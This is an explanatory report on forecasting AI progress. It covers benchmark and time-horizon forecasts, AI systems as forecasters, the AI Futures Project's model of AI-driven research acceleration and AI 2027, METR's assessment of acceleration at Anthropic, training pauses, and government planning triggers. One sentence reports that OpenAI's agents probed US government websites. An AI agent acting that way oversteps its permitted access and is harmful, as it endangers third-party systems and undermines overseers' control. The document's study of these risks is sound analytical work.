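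The benchmark forecasts were good, partly because people who answered later could take OpenAI's o3 model into account. OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

The crowd's errors were similar to those of Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method. The method's forecasts for the best available harness were also too high on SWE-bench Verified and apparently too low on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated Cybench scores because some failed to extrapolate the trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

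The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions about one company's decisions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but they show how much one confident mistake can worsen an average score.

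The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only about $19 billion.

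### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel has been slower to expect rapid progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

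The experts were wrong, but the jump from one correct answer to five, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, exaggerates the underlying improvement. The test had only 15 problems, and a reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one but had together solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that none of the four had solved.

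In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked survey respondents to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to the average since 2019 and much slower than the recent trend.

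Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, also had trouble forecasting 2026. She published her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. The table compares three of them with the latest reported values.

| Quantity | In January | Median for the end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15–40 hours | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) |
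| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given | 167 (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $135 billion without xAI |

The revenue figure is the sum of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues as given in press reports that rely on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, revenue has again grown faster than her median forecast, but it is well within her range.

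Cotra also listed tasks that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of the year, and expected four out of five of these predictions to be right. One task was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. OpenAI's hundreds of proofs from October make that prediction look doubtful.

After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra abandoned her median forecast of 24 hours as much too conservative. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks, all estimated to take people more than eight hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another forecaster who raised expectations after Opus 4.5 and then found Opus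 4.6 better than expected again.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons make sense for very long tasks. It is hard to divide an hour of debugging between several people, but a team can split a month-long project into smaller jobs. An AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects by dividing them up, and its horizon could suddenly become very long.

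The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November falls between her two forecasts. She may have overreacted to one imprecise measurement when she revised her forecast, or METR's tasks may still be too short to show what the best models can do.

### Do people overrate real-world effects?

The evidence only partly supports the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate what AI will do outside the laboratory. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, and the Institute's panel has continued to do so. But the AI Digest forecasters were close on most benchmarks, and Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly all of them.

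Forecasts of effects have been both too high and too low. Forecasters overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology, and greatly underestimated revenue. Both are easy to measure within a year. Effects on economic growth or employment take longer to measure, so there is less evidence about whether forecasters exaggerate them.

Predictions that people volunteer in public give a different impression from surveys. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI progress. For instance, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Another person predicted that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model scored about 37 percent.

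The collection's author warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. If 100 people forecast a score and their average is exactly right, but only the ten with the highest forecasts post them online, a reader who later checks those ten would conclude that forecasters are much too optimistic. The AI Digest survey has a milder version of this problem, because it recruited mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

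### Wording, shared information and stakes

Small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance by 2047. The forecast did not give the same chance to "full automation of labour", meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, until 2116.

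Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps people think of tests when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Neither date deserves much confidence if respondents would give such different answers to nearly the same question.

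Readers can also easily overlook the conditions in a question. The Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. This date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50 percent in roughly 2057. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (50/80), halfway between the experts' estimates of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

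Long-term forecasts have almost no track record. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so it did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Prediction market prices are also a poor guide to the probability of distant events, because traders must wait years to be paid. If money can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 21 years is worth only 36 cents today.

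Adding more forecasters does not help much if they all rely on the same information. Suppose that every forecaster's error is equally large on average and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 421 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but many AI forecasters read the same blogs and look at the same METR chart. If the chart is wrong, averaging won't cancel out the errors it causes.

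Some forecasters also benefit if people believe their forecasts. AI companies raise money partly on the expectation of rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that a wealthy trader could move the price in a prediction market with few participants to influence opinion about AI. Sellers of human forecasts and sellers of AI forecasts each have an interest in persuading people that their own kind is more reliable.

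### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now rival good human forecasters on many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases, such as those of share prices. In an early comparison, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected by linear extrapolation that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

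In July 2026 the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the panel's superforecasters expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Matching that score is easier than beating it, but the straight-line extrapolation still looks like a better forecast than the panel's.

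Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has some reasonable objections to comparing AI systems' scores with human scores. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, on different questions from those that AI systems answer now. Many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps. So many systems have entered that one might pass the human score by luck.

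On questions from prediction markets, the systems also receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten this price after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the market price, but this would not help it answer questions that have no market.

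Tournaments give a second test. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. Then, on 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). The cup is open to many kinds of forecaster, so this result doesn't show that AI would now beat the chosen professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

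AI systems have done much worse at predicting scientific progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models about advances that came after the models' training data ended:

- When they asked which of four methods would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.
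- When they asked whether a specific advance would happen by a certain date, every model was right about half the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time.
- When they asked for a date, every model tended to answer too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

The models predicted the timing of advances in AI more accurately than in most other sciences, but their predicted dates still tended to be too late. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6 percent. Wu and colleagues asked the models when the best score would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

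In a small comparison on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o given the same background material. But GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the participants answered after the events. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, which may not have removed all of the advantage of hindsight. The winning tournament systems combine several models and do far more research per question than the models in CUSP, so the poor CUSP results may not apply to them.

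Governments and companies often want to know how the future depends on their choices, for example how a new rule would affect the spread of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Good results on ForecastBench are therefore weaker evidence that AI systems can advise well on such choices.

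### From a trend to a probability

A forecaster can combine a trend with judgement, for example to estimate how likely METR is to publish a valid 80 percent time horizon of at least eight hours by the end of 2026. The forecast starts from 8 May, when the best measurement was 3.1 hours.

Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8/3.1) = 1.37 doublings, so the time needed is 1.37 times the doubling time. METR's trends since 2024, 2023 and 2019 have doubling times of roughly 3, 4 and 6.5 months. Those trends are for 50 percent horizons, but 80 percent horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

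The forecaster then needs a weight for each doubling time and a chance of success if that doubling time is right. The weights and chances here are illustrative:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Trend reaches 8 hours in | Weight | Chance by the end of 2026 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.1 months | September 2026 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 4 months | 5.5 months | October 2026 | 45% | 75% | 34% |
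| 6.5 months | 8.9 months | February 2027 | 25% | 20% | 5% |

None of the chances is 0 or 100 percent, because progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, and the measurements are imprecise. The last column adds up to 66 percent.

The 66 percent forecast assumes that METR can measure such a horizon and publishes the result. In an informal poll quoted on *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, a prediction-market page, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of roughly 60 percent that METR would report a comparable 50 percent horizon at the end of the year. An 80 percent horizon of eight hours should be easier to measure, because it needs fewer very long tasks. If the chance of a valid measurement is 75 percent, the forecast falls to about 49 percent, and with the staff's 60 percent it falls to 39 percent.

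The choice of trend affects the forecast even more. With a 75 percent chance of a valid measurement, someone certain of the fastest trend would forecast 68 percent, and someone certain of the slowest would forecast 15 percent. The calculation also assumes that a valid measurement is equally likely however fast progress is, although very fast progress would make it more likely that models become too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

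The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much more cautious. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Most of the survey period came before the 8 May measurement, which explains part of the difference. Doubling every four months from the earlier record of 1.5 hours would have given eight hours in February 2027 instead of October 2026.

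But the older record can't explain all of it. The experts expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours only in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. That would be a drastic slowdown. Some experts may have expected one, or they may have answered the two questions separately without noticing that their answers implied it.

The work-week figure reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is a 50 percent horizon, so it does not settle the question. METR's 80 percent horizons have been roughly four to ten times shorter, so Astra's 80 percent horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

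## Forecasting with models of what drives AI progress

Assigning weights to several doubling times does not explain why any of them would hold. METR's trend covers years when AI companies kept adding chips and researchers. If either grows more slowly, the trend should flatten, and if AI takes over part of the research, it could steepen. Some forecasters therefore model these causes and derive the trend from them.

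### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent but misses those it can't do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, which were AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

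Economic forecasts can have the same problem. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He started from the share of work that language models could affect (about 20 percent), assumed that automating 23 percent of it would be worthwhile, and multiplied these shares by the expected savings. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a future with somewhat better language models, but expects AI to learn many new tasks in ten years.

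For those tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that they are possible:

1. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in 30 years. Developers can already match both figures.
2. Developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and the laws of physics imply that its search took less than 10^45 operations.
3. Developers have probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far. Erdil assumes that the total they need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between there and 10^45.
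4. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cross 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16 to 20 percent.

Erdil halves this to about 10 percent to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Hardly any of this can be checked before 2030, whereas a forecast of a benchmark score can be proved wrong within a year. If the upper limit were 10^36 instead of 10^45, the same reasoning from 10^30 would give 50 percent. Other forecasts based on the brain have also varied widely. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Erdil concedes that starting from what AI can do now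 seems more grounded.

### Inside the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to model the causes of AI progress while keeping its forecast tied to measurements. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon becomes far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, used to work at OpenAI.

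*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the model behind the scenario. The model was built to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the horizon Lifland and Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need.

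They disagreed about that horizon and were unsure whether doublings would get quicker. The table shows how much these two choices matter in a simplified calculation from March 2025 that leaves out their adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
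| 10 working years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the right-hand column, the doublings take no more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so that column's assumption implies an infinite time horizon by December 2028. Lifland gave this assumption and steady doubling a 45 percent probability each.

The group's current model, from December 2025, adds the feedback from AI to AI research. It calculates progress in small steps of time:

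1. Start with the leading company's computing power and number of human researchers.
2. Add the help that AI gives with coding, which lets researchers set up experiments faster.
3. Add AI's research taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them.
4. Convert the resulting research into better algorithms, allowing for ideas getting harder to find.
5. Combine better algorithms with training compute to get effective compute.
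6. Use effective compute to work out how good the next AI systems are at coding and research, and return to the second step.

The calculation continues until effective compute reaches the level a milestone requires. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace the human researchers as well.

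To estimate the level required for an automated coder, the group guessed which time horizon such a system would have and extended METR's trend to it. The computer then runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges the forecaster considers plausible. This produces a spread of dates, which the forecaster can use to calculate a median or the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year. The group acknowledges that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

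When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, because experiments still need computing time. Suppose a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

What happens after AI takes over all the research depends on whether each doubling of its speed takes more or less time than the last. In the 2025 scenario's model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. In the newer model's median case, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling take 1.2 times as long, so fewer than three would fit into the same 20 months. But doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, so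 the model allows for both a rapid and a gradual takeoff.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the level for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

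| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Both alternative values for current uplift are based on evidence. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought the estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey.

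Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same people chose the values for all three forecasts, which also share assumptions about compute and research. Lifland also looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his values for it.

### How the dates moved

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. They were never the median of everyone who worked on it. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out, and three professional forecasters had a median of 2033.

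| Forecast published | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2032 | About the start of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

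A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the table understates how much earlier the forecasts became during 2026.

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from changes to the model. With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group attributes the five years as follows:

- about two years to a smaller benefit from AI's help before it can do all the coding;
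- about one year to slower expected growth in compute and staff;
- about one year to counting the computing power that experiments need;
- about one year to new values for other quantities, of which 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

Part of the first item was a programming error. The old code could multiply the pace of research by 3.06 for a system halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error made the median about nine months too early. The old model had also left out diminishing returns to research.

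New data played a much larger part in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new set of tasks and strong results from new models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the coder's forecast arrival forward by about six months.

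### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also checks how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. In early 2026 it put the pace at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's, and in August at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group judged that the scenario got coding automation right as the main development of early 2026. It judged that the scenario got two things wrong: China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the scenario misjudged how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

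The group was grading its own predictions, and some of the apparent speed-up between the two grades may come from how it did so. In August it dropped older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and the result still depended on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

Outside critics have mostly attacked the scenario rather than the equations. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, thought that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay its effects on society.

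Naam objects more specifically that, in his data from OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks than the scenario's curve implies. If he is right, a model that uses METR's trend to estimate when AI can replace programmers will give dates that are too early. Basing the forecast on coding uplift avoids this problem, but only if someone can measure uplift reliably.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

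In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. The 26 percent figure also does not measure how much AI sped up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

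In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. The private version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Forecast* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

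METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI would be making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Mainly for this reason, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

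That is a large revision to base on one company's scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If AI again accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, 1.4 implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.3, the top of the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, which may make them easier to improve on than ordinary research.

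Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was also within the range that Epoch AI's steady trend had predicted.

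Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees' impressions also don't settle how much AI speeds up AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI. Earlier research by METR found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be much larger than the increase in the pace of progress, which had only doubled. Time spent waiting for experiments could explain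 part of the difference.

The evidence supports a speed-up of uncertain size at Anthropic, but it does not show that the loop could run without people. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the loop could get stronger while people remain part of it.

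Other companies report something similar. *2027*, a post by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. The post also says that OpenAI had classed its new model Astra 6.2 as having "High" capability in AI self-improvement. These are the companies' own judgements, and neither gives an estimate to compare with METR's.

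Mowshowitz takes METR's findings seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he suggests that some forecasters are overreacting after failing to update earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts moved by one to three years in three months, so another large revision in either direction would not be surprising.

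### Shortages and pauses

A trend line does not show which inputs could run short. AI companies need chips, including memory chips, and electricity to run them. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and takes 2.8 years to increase a thousandfold. If a shortage cuts the growth in training compute to twofold a year, the same increase takes 3.9 years. If the shortage also leaves researchers less computing power for experiments, so that algorithms improve only twofold a year, it takes five years.

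A causal model can include such a shortage, but someone still has to predict it. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project was already allowing for slower growth in compute. By August 2026, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, expected more investment in computing than he had in December, which would make compute grow faster.

Companies can also choose to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

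These pauses do not seem to have changed the trend much. By 26 November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a smaller model, Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A two-week pause is short compared with a doubling time of around four months, and researchers can do other work in the meantime.

A longer pause would matter more, but the AI Futures Project now deliberately leaves it out. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen must also include the chance of a slowdown. For example, suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 25 percent, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent.

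The chance of a slowdown also depends on the pace of progress. The pauses of 2026 followed incidents and warnings about what the newest models could do, so faster progress may make a long pause more likely. A forecaster who treats the pace of progress and the chance of a slowdown as unrelated could assign too much probability to the earliest dates.

### Planning for several paths

With so much disagreement, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Governments can prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI in the same way.

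Their approach bases each decision on the evidence relevant to it. In their view, governments should strengthen security when new capabilities change the balance between attackers and defenders, for instance in computer networks. Governments can help workers in response to observed changes in jobs and productivity. Investment in innovation can continue whatever the forecast.

A plan should also state in advance which observations would change it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples that would count against slower scenarios: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of about a work week is shorter than the first requires. Anthropic's 26 percent is about half the share the second requires, but leading a piece of research under supervision may not be the same as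 substantially automating it.

Such a trigger works only if people can tell when it has been reached. Anthropic judged that its mid-July models had not crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. If a company's estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, the choice of method can determine whether the threshold is crossed. A government that intends to act on such a figure needs to decide beforehand who will measure it, with what data, and what to do if the result is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.
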